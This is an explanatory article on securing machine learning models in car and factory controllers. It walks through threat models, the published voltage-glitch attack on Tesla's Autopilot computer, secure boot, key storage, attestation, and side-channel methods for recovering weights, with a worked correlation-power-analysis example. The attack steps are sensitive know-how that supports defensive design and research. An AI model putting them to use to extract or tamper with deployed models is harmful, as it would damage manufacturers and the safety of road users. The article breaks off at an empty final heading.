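# Protecting machine learning models on vehicle and factory hardware: attacks, design practice and patents

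## What is protected on an embedded controller, and from whom

An embedded model is a trained machine learning model that runs on a device's own small computer rather than on a remote server. Cars use such models to recognise pedestrians, lane markings and traffic signs in camera images, and factories use them to inspect parts and control motors. The computer, or controller, is an electronic control unit (ECU) in a vehicle and often a programmable logic controller (PLC) in a machine. Once the firm that trained the model sells the controller with the model inside, the buyer, the workshop and anyone who finds it in a scrapyard can open the housing and attach instruments to the board.

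Most of these models are neural networks, which pass their input through layers of multiplications and additions. The arrangement of the layers is the network's architecture, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly correcting the network's errors on many examples. Anyone who obtains both the architecture and the weights has a complete copy of the model.

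Protecting a model on an embedded controller means keeping the model secret and keeping its outputs correct, and a measure that does one may not help with the other. For example, encrypting the stored weights does not stop someone from sticking a pattern on a road sign to mislead the model.

### A pedestrian detector on its way into a car

Karjol and Hanna (2026), in *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety*, trained a network to find pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, cars and other objects in images from a driving camera. The network has 11.2 million weights and was trained on 70,000 labelled images to match both the human labels and the outputs of a larger network, with 43.7 million weights, that they had trained first. Training the small network took 4.9 hours on rented hardware, so computing time was not the costly part. The architecture and images are public, but a carmaker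 would have its own recordings and would have paid people to label them. A rival that copied the carmaker's model would avoid that expense.

Training produces weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Before the network goes into a vehicle, engineers usually compress it by quantization, replacing each weight *w* with an integer *q* between −128 and 127 and storing one scale *s* for each group of weights, so that *w* ≈ *s* × *q*. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.374 becomes the integer 37, and the network then calculates with 0.37. As Shin explains in *Is INT8 Portable?* (2026), the chip multiplies the integers, adds the products exactly in 32 bits, then rescales and rounds the sum for the next layer.

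Compression shrank the small detector from about 45 megabytes to about 11 and slightly reduced its accuracy. Its score fell from 0.532 to 0.502 on a common scale from 0 to 1, which counts a detection as right if its box overlaps the true one by at least half. The larger network's score fell from 0.595 to 0.456, below that of the small one. Neither is accurate enough for use on the road. The compressed small detector found 42% of the labelled objects, and a quarter of its detections were false.

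Models on small hardware normally use 8-bit integers. The survey *Neural Network Quantization for Microcontrollers* (2025) covers chips that support numbers with even fewer bits, but the recent projects it reviews on those chips still used 8-bit integers. An accelerator, or NPU, is a chip or part of a chip built to run neural networks quickly. The one in *FALCON* (2026), a design for camera perception in automated driving, cannot compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers. An attacker therefore finds the integer version of the model in the car, and the original stays with the developer.

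Karjol and Hanna measured speed on two NVIDIA graphics cards and left tests on automotive-grade hardware to later work. A vehicle would need something like Texas Instruments' TDA4VPE-Q1, a driver-assistance processor that performs up to 16 trillion 8-bit operations a second. It has up to 8 megabytes of shared memory on the chip, too little for the 11-megabyte detector. The weights would therefore be stored in a separate flash chip, which keeps its contents without power. When the car starts, software would copy them into external working memory, and the accelerator would fetch them from there, layer by layer, for every image. Both transfers would send the weights across the circuit board. Texas Instruments lists secure boot, which checks software signatures at start-up, and a hardware security module, a protected part of the chip that holds keys, but only "on select part numbers", so whether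 a car has them depends on which part its maker ordered.

The network then scales each camera image to 640 by 640 pixels and returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Other software uses that list to decide whether to brake.

The same model file can give different answers on different processors. Shin ran one compressed image classifier, with identical scales, on several processors using the same 1,000 images. Two processors that used the same integer routines agreed on every image. Between processors with different routines, 35 to 42 answers differed, although overall accuracy stayed the same. Any check that compares a device's answers with a reference has to allow for these differences, or it will report faults in working hardware.

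### A model that controls a machine

Beckhoff, a German automation company, sells a transport system called XPlanar in which magnetic coils levitate and move a carrier. The controller reads 50 magnetic sensors and sets the currents in 24 coils, 4,000 times a second. Beckhoff's software contains a neural network that estimates the carrier's position.

In *End-to-End Low-Level Neural Control*, Hartmann, Stranghöner and Neumann (2025) replaced the whole control software with a neural network. They recorded 4.6 hours of sensor readings and coil commands and trained the network to imitate Beckhoff's controller. This alone failed to keep the carrier floating because small errors added up, so they disturbed the carrier on purpose, recorded how the original controller recovered, and trained on that too, which worked. They presented this as control research, but it also shows that somebody with access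 to a machine's inputs and outputs can reproduce much of what its controller does without reading any weights.

This network ran on an industrial PC and had 250 microseconds for each step. Two versions needed at most 137 and 242 microseconds, but a larger one needed 478 and was too slow. Other factory models are far smaller. *Enhancing Field-Oriented Control of Electric Drives with Tiny Neural Network* (2025) describes a motor-control network with 1,400 parameters and a deadline of about 33 microseconds. According to Drives & Controls' *Module adds AI to industrial controls and I/O*, Siemens offers an accelerator module for its S7-1500 controllers that uses a trained network stored on an SD card. Someone with access to the control cabinet could take the card. Accelerators are also moving into the smaller controllers in cars. STMicroelectronics has announced what it calls the first automotive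 microcontroller with a built-in accelerator, with production planned for the fourth quarter of 2026.

### What changes when the model leaves the server

When a model runs on a server, an outsider can send inputs and read answers, but the operator sees every request and can count them, slow them down or close the account. On a device the outsider has more options. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) lists them: reading the model out of flash memory, capturing it while it runs, or sending it many chosen inputs and rebuilding it from the answers.

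*Tessera* (Naskar, 2026) shows how little the second option can require. Naskar recovered every weight of three networks, byte for byte, on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a board whose main processor and accelerator share one memory. The experiment exploited no software flaw, but it required administrator rights, which the buyer of a car does not normally have and must first break in to get.

*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) examines phone apps that install an identical model on every handset, so an attacker who breaks into one handset learns the model and its defences on all the others. The same reasoning applies to cars, because carmakers install the same detector across a whole vehicle series.

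Defences on a microcontroller have little memory to work with. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists three typical microcontrollers with between 340 kilobytes and 1 megabyte of working memory, compared with 8 gigabytes for a phone. Kiri and colleagues add that the specially protected memory on such microcontrollers amounts to tens of kilobytes, so a whole network will generally not fit inside it. Their system runs the network outside that area and uses a small piece of protected code to guard it. This added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07% of the running time, on a board that evidently needed more than a second per answer. For the levitating carrier, 0.83 milliseconds is more than three control steps. A faster processor would shorten the delay, but an engineer still cannot judge from the percentage alone whether a defence fits.

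The pedestrian detector also has a deadline, though a looser one. *FALCON* allows 100 milliseconds per image, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. At ten images a second, the detector processes 36,000 images an hour in ordinary driving. To prevent attackers from copying a model through repeated queries, Kiri and colleagues let its owner limit the number of runs. That suits a medical device that analyses a few recordings a day, but a pedestrian detector would be a hazard if it stopped after 10,000 images.

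A server can refuse a request that it suspects is an attack, but a brake assistant or motor controller that stops responding may cause an accident. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control*, therefore plan for backup controllers or simple fixed rules to take over when the neural network's output looks wrong. Their motor controller uses the network in place of a physical sensor to estimate the rotor's position. They tried four methods of recognising unfamiliar inputs, and no single method caught every kind of disturbance.

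Cars and machines stay in use for a decade or more, and the chips soldered to their boards stay in place, so the designer has to choose defences against attacks that nobody has published yet. Discarded units also give attackers cheap hardware to practise on.

### Assets and threats

The weights, the architecture, the input data and the correctness of the output should all be protected on the controller. The weights include the quantization scales, because accuracy can depend on them. When Shin ran a model with ready-made scales on a Qualcomm accelerator, the chip ignored the scales without an error message, and accuracy dropped from 75% to 0.5%.

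Copying, or model extraction, threatens the first two. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes attackers who want a copy that gives the same answers as the original, including its mistakes, from those who want only equally good performance. Hiding the weights obstructs the first kind of attacker, but the second can manage with recorded answers, as the levitation experiment suggests. Joud and colleagues also point out that a faithful copy helps with further attacks, because its holder can look for the detector's blind spots in private, without time pressure or the risk of setting off an alarm.

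Tampering threatens the model's output. The attacker changes the stored weights, replaces the model, or disturbs the chip during the calculation (fault injection). Kiri and colleagues add a variant in which malicious software leaves the network unchanged and forges its result, for example by reporting to the brakes that the road is clear.

An attacker can manipulate inputs without access to the chip. The attacker alters what the camera captures, sometimes too slightly for people to notice, so that an intact network gives a wrong answer. Private inputs can also leak from the device, exposing images such as faces in the street, the driver or a customer's unreleased workpiece. Joud and colleagues cite an experiment that recovered images of handwritten digits from the power consumption of an accelerator.

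Research covers these threats unevenly. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 17 studies of attacks and 44 of defences. About a quarter of the attack studies and half of the defence studies dealt with theft of the model. About a third of the attack studies dealt with manipulated inputs, but none of the defence studies did. Part of that gap is probably due to the search, which required phrases such as "on-device inference" or "mobile AI" and so missed general work on robust networks. Even so, the focus on protecting the model as property rather than protecting its behaviour is striking for hardware that may have to brake a car.

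### Who attacks, and with what access

| Attacker | Access | Likely aim |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor | Buys the product; has a laboratory and months of time | Copy the weights or the behaviour |
| Owner who tunes the device | Full possession; needs it to keep working afterwards | Remove limits, unlock functions |
| Thief | Possession for a short time, no passwords | Defeat driver recognition, read stored images |
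| Saboteur | A network connection, a service tool or brief contact | Wrong output at a chosen moment |
| Compromised supplier | The model, the software tools or the chip before delivery | Any of these |

Competitors can sometimes get a design without the device, and no lock on the controller prevents that. The textbook chapter *Security & Privacy* gives the example of Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who allegedly took designs from Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, and started a rival firm. The chapter's example of sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges in an Iranian nuclear plant. It reached the plant's controllers through Siemens Step7, the software that engineers used to program them.

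Suppliers have the widest access. Scholz and colleagues describe four steps that turn a trained network into code on the chip: import, quantization, optimization and code generation. Shin found that two accelerators gave correct results only with the chip maker's quantization software. The complete model therefore passes through another company's tools before the first car ships.

The owner and the competitor are the hardest to keep out, since they can work undisturbed at a bench. VECODI and Tessera both exclude power measurement and fault injection from the attacks they cover, and both treat the chip as trusted. This is common practice, so "secure against physical access" may cover someone who reads the flash memory but not someone who measures the chip's power use or injects faults.

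### How to read a patent document

Companies publish little about how they protect the models in their products. Patents are a partial exception, because an inventor must publicly describe an invention to get the right to stop others from using it.

The patent office normally publishes a patent application 18 months after the first filing, whatever its merits. An examiner then decides whether to grant a patent, often after the applicant has narrowed the text. At most offices, the letter A after the number marks a published application and B a granted patent. In Germany, the applicant can wait up to seven years before requesting examination, so an old application without a grant has not necessarily failed.

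A patent's description explains the invention, usually with drawings and many variants. Only the claims, the numbered sentences at the end, define what the owner may forbid. An independent claim stands alone. An invented example for the pedestrian detector might read: "1. A method in which a controller stores weights in encrypted form, decrypts them inside the accelerator and evaluates a camera image with them." A dependent claim refers back to another claim and adds a feature: "2. The method of claim 1, in which the controller derives the key from manufacturing variations of the chip." Every added feature makes a patent easier to obtain but also easier to avoid. For example, a rival who decrypts the weights in the main processor does not do everything in claim 1 and therefore does not literally infringe either claim.

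The priority date is normally the date of the first filing. The applicant then has twelve months to file in other countries and keep that date. A patent applies only where an office has granted it, so one invention often leads to a family of documents, for example a German, an American and a Chinese one. Their claims may differ, and one application may succeed while another fails. The European Patent Office examines a single application for most of Europe. An international application, marked WO, lets the applicant choose countries later and never becomes a patent by itself.

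Patent examiners compare the claims with the prior art, which is everything made public before the effective filing date. That date is the priority date if the first filing already contained the invention. Examiners reject a claim as not new if a single earlier source discloses all its features, and as obvious if a specialist would have arrived at it easily, perhaps by combining two sources. Research papers count as prior art, including the inventors' own, although the United States gives inventors a year after publishing to file.

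A patent does not show that any product uses the idea or that the idea works. Companies apply for patents on inventions they never build, sometimes to keep their freedom to work in a field or to have patents to trade. The description must enable a specialist to carry out the invention, but the examiner judges this from the documents and does not run the method on a controller, time it or attack it.

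## A driving computer opened by a voltage glitch, and the protections it was meant to have

Autopilot, the computer that runs the driver-assistance networks in Tesla's cars, checks its software at start-up and encrypts much of its data. In December 2023, Niclas Kühnapfel, Christian Werling and Hans Niklas Jacob, three doctoral students at the Technical University of Berlin, showed that a brief drop in voltage could get them past the start-up check. They presented the attack at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Hamburg.

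### What the attack required

In a voltage glitch, the attacker lowers a chip's supply voltage for an instant to make it compute wrongly. A drop at a random moment has no effect or crashes the chip, but a drop during a security check may make the chip continue as though the check had succeeded. Werling described the same principle in the team's earlier attack on Tesla's infotainment computer, where the processor "has a hiccup, skips an instruction and accepts our manipulated code" (Engadget, *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free*).

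The researchers needed a workbench and their own HW3 board, the version Tesla introduced in 2019. They bought the board from a local scrap dealer, according to The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode*, and Notebookcheck's *Tesla's Autopilot hacked by German students* says their tools cost 600 euros. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024) adds that the team built its own electronics, altered the board several times and spent several months on adjustments. A competitor or a determined owner could do this, but not a thief with a few minutes at a parked car.

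Keysight considers much of that time unnecessary and writes that any professional hardware laboratory could repeat the attack with commercial equipment. Keysight sells such equipment, so it has an interest in this view, but the team's later figures also suggest that the attack is easy to repeat. In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues attacked the newer HW4 computer and succeeded 292 times in 60,083 attempts, or about once in 206. At about 33 attempts a second, the whole series took half an hour. They measured only one chip, and others may behave differently.

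### What the researchers obtained

Before Autopilot's main processors start, a small security processor checks the signatures of their software. The glitch made this processor accept an altered recovery version of Linux that allowed remote login. The researchers then had root privileges, or unrestricted rights over the operating system.

The talk's abstract, *Back in the Driver's Seat* (Chaos Computer Club, 2023), lists program code, user data and several cryptographic keys, including one that is unique to the device and identifies it to Tesla's servers. According to Keysight, the team also showed video clips of irregular driver behaviour that it had found on the board, but it could not access some other data because of encryption.

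The Berliner wrote that the students had gained insight into how the cars' AI learns, but the abstract does not list the machine learning models among the things extracted. It says that the platform protects the models from competitors. According to the later talk on HW4, the team came closer to the models by finding a way to reach the key that encrypts the weights.

The researchers' stated purpose was to make independent crash investigations possible, not to copy models. They argued that the same security keeps outsiders from accessing camera recordings that could help explain a crash. A carmaker that fixes the vulnerability will protect its models better but also make such investigations harder.

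### What Tesla changed afterwards

The team told Tesla what it had found, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Berlin hackers take Tesla's autopilot apart*. Tesla had not publicly responded when Halfacree (2024) reported on the talk in *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers*. On HW4, the researchers had to remove more components from the board, but the attack was otherwise mostly the same, and they noted "no new mitigations". Tesla had designed HW4, which came out in 2023, before the December talk, so only a later chip could show whether the company reacted.

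An update cannot repair the first check at start-up, because the program that performs it is in read-only memory. Tesla can still act in other ways, such as having its servers refuse a key it knows to be stolen. The team's infotainment attack had given owners a way to unlock functions they had not paid for, and Halfacree writes that Tesla quickly resolved this.

The Berlin researchers later published *Three Glitches to Rule One Car* (2025) at an academic security conference. According to the summary in Breier and Hou's *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), the team took over all three subsystems of the computer in a connected electric vehicle, two with voltage glitches and one with an electromagnetic pulse.

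Keysight found it surprising that a chip for such a sensitive task had no protection against faults. Breier and Hou do not discuss Tesla's reasons, but their analysis shows how a carmaker can follow the industry's own standard and still overlook the problem. ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, gives three example methods for rating how feasible an attack is:

- One method looks only at the attacker's route. It rates every attack that needs physical access "very low", whatever the chip.
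- Another multiplies four factors into a score. With physical access the score cannot exceed 0.91, and everything up to 1.05 counts as "very low".
- The remaining method adds points for time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment. More points mean a less feasible attack.

The points method can give the same attack any of its four ratings. Breier and Hou calculated the points for an electromagnetic fault that defeats a start-up or update check. For the first attacker, who needs months to work out the attack, the total is 27 points, or "very low". For an owner who repeats the published attack on the same chip in their own car, it is only 11 points, or "high". Breier and Hou therefore propose that manufacturers assume that a chip has no resistance to faults until somebody has evaluated it, and that the attacker already knows the method.

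### Fixed keys and secure boot

A chip's protection starts with a few numbers that the manufacturer permanently writes into it. One is normally a secret key. Another is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, of the manufacturer's root certificate.

Kühnapfel and colleagues traced how HW4 uses that fingerprint. When the power comes on, a program in read-only memory loads the root certificate from flash and compares its fingerprint with the fixed one. The root certificate authenticates a second certificate, which authenticates a third. The chip uses the third to check the signature on the first piece of start-up software. Each piece of software then checks the next, up to Linux.

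Secure boot stops someone from replacing the software in flash, for instance with a version that ignores a speed limit, but it doesn't keep anything secret. Anyone can read a signed file, so weights that are only signed are as easy to copy as unsigned ones.

The whole chain also depends on the first comparison. If a glitch makes the chip accept an attacker's root certificate, the later checks provide no protection even when they work correctly, because the attacker can sign the remaining software with their own keys. A designer can have the chip repeat the comparison and refuse to start if the results disagree. The designer can also add circuits that detect faults.

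Such measures need testing. Breier and Hou cite an evaluation of a cipher circuit with a parity bit, an extra bit that reveals when one other bit has flipped. The parity bit was ineffective against a laser, which typically flipped several neighbouring bits. Researchers have also induced faults in lockstep processors certified to the highest automotive safety level. These processors run each calculation on two cores and compare the results, but this design is meant to catch accidental faults rather than deliberate ones.

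### Security modules and isolated execution

A hardware security module keeps keys away from the main processor. The main processor sends it data and receives a signature or the decrypted data, but never the key. Malicious software on the main processor can therefore use a key through the module but cannot steal it. The neural network runs elsewhere because it is far too large for the module.

The module is a small computer too, and it can be the target. In Autopilot the glitch hit the security processor that performs this work, so the researchers' own code ran in the place where the keys were. Kühnapfel and colleagues list what an attacker can extract from HW4:

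| Key | Use | Extractable? |
|---|---|---|
| Board key | Identifies the computer to Tesla's servers | Yes |
| Storage key | Encrypts the storage chip | Possibly |
| Weight key | Encrypts the networks' weights | Yes |
| Keys built into the chip | Encrypt or generate other keys | Apparently not |

The built-in keys seem to have stayed secret because the cryptographic circuit loads them directly into slots that software cannot read. The board key and the weight key passed through a processor's ordinary memory instead. The team advises designers to use such slots wherever possible.

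Isolated execution reserves part of the main processor's memory that the operating system cannot read. A program can decrypt weights there without being observed, even by an intruder with root privileges. The weak point is usually the accelerator, which fetches weights from memory by itself. If those weights lie outside the protected part, the intruder can read them. Naskar's experiment used a board of this kind.

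Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) also warns that an "unprotected accelerator path" may allow whoever controls the operating system to read or change decrypted weights. A manufacturer therefore has to trust the driver, the software that operates the accelerator, even though ordinary security tools barely monitor it.

### Encrypted weights

The simplest form of weight encryption keeps the file encrypted in flash and decrypts it into working memory when the device starts. This prevents someone who removes the flash chip or takes the SD card from a control cabinet from reading the weights. But while the car is running, the pedestrian detector's decrypted weights would sit in a separate memory chip and cross the circuit board.

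Tesla's design for HW4 avoids this. Kühnapfel and colleagues describe it in roughly these steps:

1. The car downloads the encrypted weights. Tesla's server also sends the weight key in a signed and encrypted message.
2. A safety processor on the chip checks the signature and decrypts the weight key.
3. The chip encrypts the weight key again, this time with one of its built-in keys, and saves it in flash.
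4. When the networks have to run, the chip recovers the weight key, loads the encrypted weights into protected memory belonging to the accelerator and decrypts them there. The readable weights never leave that memory.

Between steps 2 and 3, the weight key is stored unencrypted in the safety processor's memory. Someone who controls that processor can read the key and could then, in principle, decrypt the downloaded file on any computer without using the accelerator. The researchers name the weights as the property most at risk. They demonstrated access to the key but did not show a decrypted network.

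Breier and Hou recommend giving each vehicle its own keys, so that opening one unit does not endanger the rest. This works well for keys that unlock diagnostic functions but helps much less with a model, because every car in the series contains the same weights and a competitor needs to decrypt only one copy.

Few manufacturers design their own chips as Tesla did, so most depend on what chip makers offer. The usual feature lists don't show whether the weights are safe, because a chip can have both secure boot and a hardware security module and still run a network from unencrypted working memory. Buyers need to find out where the weights are decrypted. If software decrypts them into external memory, they can be read on the board. If a circuit at the edge of the chip decrypts them as they arrive, they can be read only inside the chip, though perhaps by the operating system too. Decrypting them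 in memory reserved for the accelerator also protects them from the operating system, provided that the key is equally well protected.

Tesla's earlier computers had weaker protection. Autopilot 2 and 2.5 used NVIDIA's Tegra X2 chip and kept their data in unencrypted storage, so anyone able to read the storage chip could copy whatever Tesla had not encrypted separately. The Tegra X2 has secure boot, but *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, which Katze presented at the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2025, describes a flaw in the chip's permanent start-up program. The flaw affects every Tegra X2, and no update can remove it.

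### Signed updates and closed debug ports

When a carmaker improves its pedestrian detector, it sends out a new file, and the controller checks the file's signature before installing it. This prevents outsiders from installing a manipulated network. The controller should also reject genuine but outdated files, because an attacker might want to bring back an old version with a known weakness. It does this using a counter that can only go up. As with secure boot, the signature does not hide the weights, so the manufacturer also has to encrypt the update.

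A fault can also reverse the result of a signature check. Pozzobon and co-authors (2023) used electromagnetic pulses to defeat the update process of two entirely different gateway controllers, which connect a car's internal networks. One was from Volkswagen and the other from BMW, and neither needed hardware modifications. According to Breier and Hou, Pozzobon's team could then run their own code, extract firmware and secrets, and re-enable debug access. The team concluded that the industry needs to revise its general procedure for secure updates.

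Engineers use debug ports to read a chip's memory and stop its programs during development. If the manufacturer leaves one open in the finished product, an attacker can read decrypted weights directly from memory, and the other protections hardly matter. Breier and Hou therefore advise manufacturers to check every port on the production version before paying for tests against more difficult attacks. They cite a 2018 study in which researchers read the firmware of several vehicle controllers through such ports.

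Closing a port can mean disabling it permanently or requiring a cryptographic login. Workshops sometimes need access, which is a reason to choose the login, but an attacker can glitch that check too. In another study from 2018, researchers glitched the permission check for reading an instrument cluster's memory. They needed about 300,000 attempts and three days to obtain the complete firmware.

Attackers often do not have to break the encryption. Breier and Hou examined ten published hardware attacks on vehicle parts, and seven of them used a debug, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update function. Only four included an attack on a cryptographic calculation. They chose the studies by hand, so these counts do not show how common each kind of attack is. All ten attacks succeeded, so the sample includes no controller that resisted attack.

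### Attestation and the release of model keys

Attestation lets a manufacturer avoid delivering a model to a controller whose software somebody has altered. While the controller starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of each piece of software and signs the list of fingerprints with its own key. A server outside the device compares the list with the approved versions and sends the model key only if they match.

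The board key in Autopilot identifies the computer to Tesla's servers, but it cannot by itself prove what software the computer runs. Anyone who extracts the key could also impersonate that computer. Attestation likewise depends on keeping a signing key secret, and it also requires the earliest software in the chain to be genuine. An attacker who has replaced that software can make it report the approved fingerprints.

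Microsoft's post recommends that before a server releases model weights or keys to a customer-owned device, it should have evidence about the device, called attestation, and about the files that will run on it. The evidence about the files is provenance, a verifiable record of where a file came from and which system built it. Microsoft asks for both because an approved device can load a manipulated model, and a genuine model can end up on a compromised device. A signature alone is not enough, since an intruder in the developer's build system could have had a manipulated file signed. The post reports no tests of these measures.

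Microsoft also distinguishes theft of stored files from theft at runtime, when a compromised program holds the decrypted weights. Attestation at start-up gives little protection against a break-in an hour later. Microsoft therefore treats the release of a model as a renewable lease, which expires when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. Software measurements cannot detect a probe on the circuit board, and the post refers to physical controls for that threat.

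A lease is awkward for a vehicle because cars spend time in underground garages and other places without reception. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that working offline can also delay security updates. Microsoft expects disconnected devices to carry out the checks locally and to postpone risky operations if their hardware cannot provide acceptable evidence. That may be possible for a factory inspection, but a moving car has to keep detecting pedestrians. The carmaker could renew the lease only while the car is parked, or have the car switch to a simple backup function when the lease expires, like the one Scholz and colleagues plan for their motor controller. Neither option stops someone from using weights they have already copied, because an expired lease has no effect outside the device.

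## Recovering weights from power and electromagnetic measurements

Tesla's HW4 computer decrypts its weights only in the accelerator's own memory, so nobody can read them on the circuit board. But the current the accelerator draws when it multiplies by the weights depends slightly on the numbers it multiplies. An attacker can measure that current, or record the chip's electromagnetic field with a small antenna held nearby. A physical by-product of computing like this is a side channel, and a recording of it during one run of the model is a trace.

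Secure boot and encrypted storage do not prevent this attack, because it works on a device that is running its original software correctly. The attacker needs the device, inputs they know or choose, and usually a large number of traces.

### How traces give away a weight

A neuron, the basic unit of a network, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the products. A chip usually does this in steps. If z(i) is the running sum before step i, x(i) the input and w(i) the weight, then

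z(i+1) = w(i) × x(i) + z(i), starting from z(0) = 0.

Nine 8-bit weights have 256⁹ possible combinations, too many to try. But after the first step, the running sum depends on only one weight. The attacker can test all 256 candidates for that weight, calculate the sum with the best one, and move on to the next weight. Recovering all nine this way takes 9 × 256 = 2,304 guesses.

Testing a guess requires a leakage model, which is a rule for predicting how a number inside the chip affects the measurement. Researchers mostly base this rule on one of two counts. The Hamming weight is the number of ones in the binary form of a number. The Hamming distance is the number of bits that change when a new number overwrites an old one. When a sum goes from 1 (binary 001) to 4 (binary 100), the new Hamming weight is 1 and the Hamming distance is 2.

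Suppose the running sum is 1 and the next weight is 1, 2 or 3. The attacker runs the network with four different inputs, records the leakage in arbitrary units, and works out how many bits of the new sum would be set for each candidate:

| Input | Measured leakage | Set bits if weight is 1 | Set bits if weight is 2 | Set bits if weight is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
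| 3 | 7.2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Correlation with the measurement | | 0.88 | −0.11 | 0.998 |

With input 3 and weight 3, for example, the new sum is 1 + 9 = 10, or 1010 in binary, which has two set bits. The last row contains Pearson's correlation coefficient. For predictions h and measurements t with averages h̄ and t̄, it is

r = Σ(h − h̄)(t − t̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(t − t̄)²).

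The correlation coefficient equals 1 when predictions and measurements rise and fall in exact proportion. Constant offsets and units do not affect it, so the attacker does not need to know how much current one bit draws. The correct weight here is 3, but weight 1 also scores 0.88. With only a little more noise, weight 1 could score higher than the correct weight, so real attacks need thousands or millions of traces.

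This method, correlation power analysis, comes from attacks on cryptographic keys. It can fail to distinguish between weights, even when they are small integers. If the running sum had started at 0, the attacker could not have told weight 1 from weight 2, because doubling a binary number shifts its bits to the left and leaves the number of ones unchanged.

### From a microcontroller to a graphics processor

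In *CSI NN* (2019), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues were among the first to use the method on neural networks. They mainly targeted an ARM Cortex-M3, a common 32-bit microcontroller, running at 84 MHz. They opened the chip's package to get a better signal, although they considered this unnecessary with suitable antennas.

The researchers could count the neurons in a trace by eye because the multiplications look different from the activation function that follows them, a simple operation applied to each finished sum. How long this operation took showed which function the developer had chosen. On an older 8-bit chip, ReLU, the most popular activation function, took about 6 microseconds to replace negative sums with zero, while softmax took more than 700.

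Batina and colleagues then recovered the weights by correlation. A network for recognising handwritten digits, with four hidden layers of 200 neurons each, classified 98.16% of the test images correctly, and the copy classified 98.15% correctly. For an image classifier with 8-bit weights, the original's accuracy was 78.47% and the copy's was 78.11%, and the attack took about 50,000 traces. They concluded that the effort grows in proportion to the size of the network.

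A graphics processor is a harder target because it runs many calculations at once and their timing varies. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) attacked two of NVIDIA's small Jetson boards in *BarraCUDA*, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They removed the heat sink and placed a probe between capacitors next to the chip. They also loaded weights of their own choosing onto a separate, identical board to find out when each weight affects the signal. The network was EfficientNet-B0, a widely used image classifier.

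| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integers |
| Layers attacked | 2 | 1 |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Traces needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to record them | 10 days | 1 day |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

This was a small part of the network, which has millions of parameters. Horvath and colleagues wrote that they lacked the computing resources to extract the whole model, but that a well-funded company or state would have enough.

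Their rate gives a rough idea of the effort needed to recover the 11.2 million weights of the pedestrian detector described earlier. At ten images a second, recording 3 million traces would take three and a half days. At five minutes per weight, the analysis would take 106 years on one computer, or about 39 days on a thousand.

That estimate is probably too low, because the deeper layers of an 8-bit network are harder to attack. The Orin Nano multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds all four products to the sum in a single instruction. An attacker therefore has to guess four weights together, which means 4.3 billion candidates instead of 256. Horvath and colleagues avoided this in a small test network by setting three of every four inputs to zero. They had not yet tested whether an attacker can control the inputs to a deeper layer well enough to do this, as those inputs are the outputs of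 the layer before.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access. A carmaker cannot follow that advice once it has sold the car.

### Measuring only whether a neuron switches on

An attacker can also measure the activation function instead of the multiplications. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024; final version 2026) applies this approach to networks that use ReLU. "Hard-label" means the device returns only its decision, such as "pedestrian", without a confidence score. Most earlier methods of calculating exact weights from a network's answers needed very precise scores.

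With ReLU, each neuron is either on or off, depending on whether its sum is positive. The attack uses the traces to tell which, in three steps:

1. Find one input that switches the neuron on and another that leaves it off.
2. Test the point halfway between them, keep the half that contains the change, and repeat until the two inputs almost coincide. There the neuron's sum is practically zero.
3. Collect enough of these points to solve a system of equations for the weights.

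For example, a neuron that calculates 2a + 4b − 8 from two inputs a and b switches at a = 4, b = 0 and at a = 0, b = 2. These two points determine the line a + 2b − 4 = 0, which describes the same neuron with every number halved. The attacker never learns the true scale but doesn't need to, because larger weights in the next layer compensate for the smaller ones here. The attacker does need the sign, and finds it by checking which choice fits the next layer's equations. The attacker then repeats the procedure layer by layer.

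Coqueret and colleagues tested the measurement on 12 neurons running on an ARM Cortex-M7 microcontroller. A single trace gave the right state 85.9% of the time. Finding one switching point takes about 40 measurements, and a single error makes the result wrong, so only 0.2% of the points would be right. Taking a majority vote over 13 traces raises the accuracy of each measurement to 99.9% and the share of correct points to 96%.

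For the complete extractions, the researchers assumed error-free measurements. They copied a network with 1.7 million parameters, and the copy gave the same answer as the original on 93.2% of test images. A copy of a shortened MobileNet, a network designed for phones, matched its original on 88.4%. Most of the disagreement came from the last layer, which has no ReLU and which they had to train rather than extract. For comparison, a new network trained on the same inputs and the device's answers agreed with the shortened MobileNet on only 21.1% of images.

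The larger extraction took about 67 million queries. At 13 traces per query, it would need roughly 870 million traces, so the results show that the mathematics works but not that anyone has copied such a network from a real chip. The tests also used 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. In an 8-bit network, each input to a layer can take only 256 values, so an attacker could not locate the switching points as precisely.

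### Why whole networks resist

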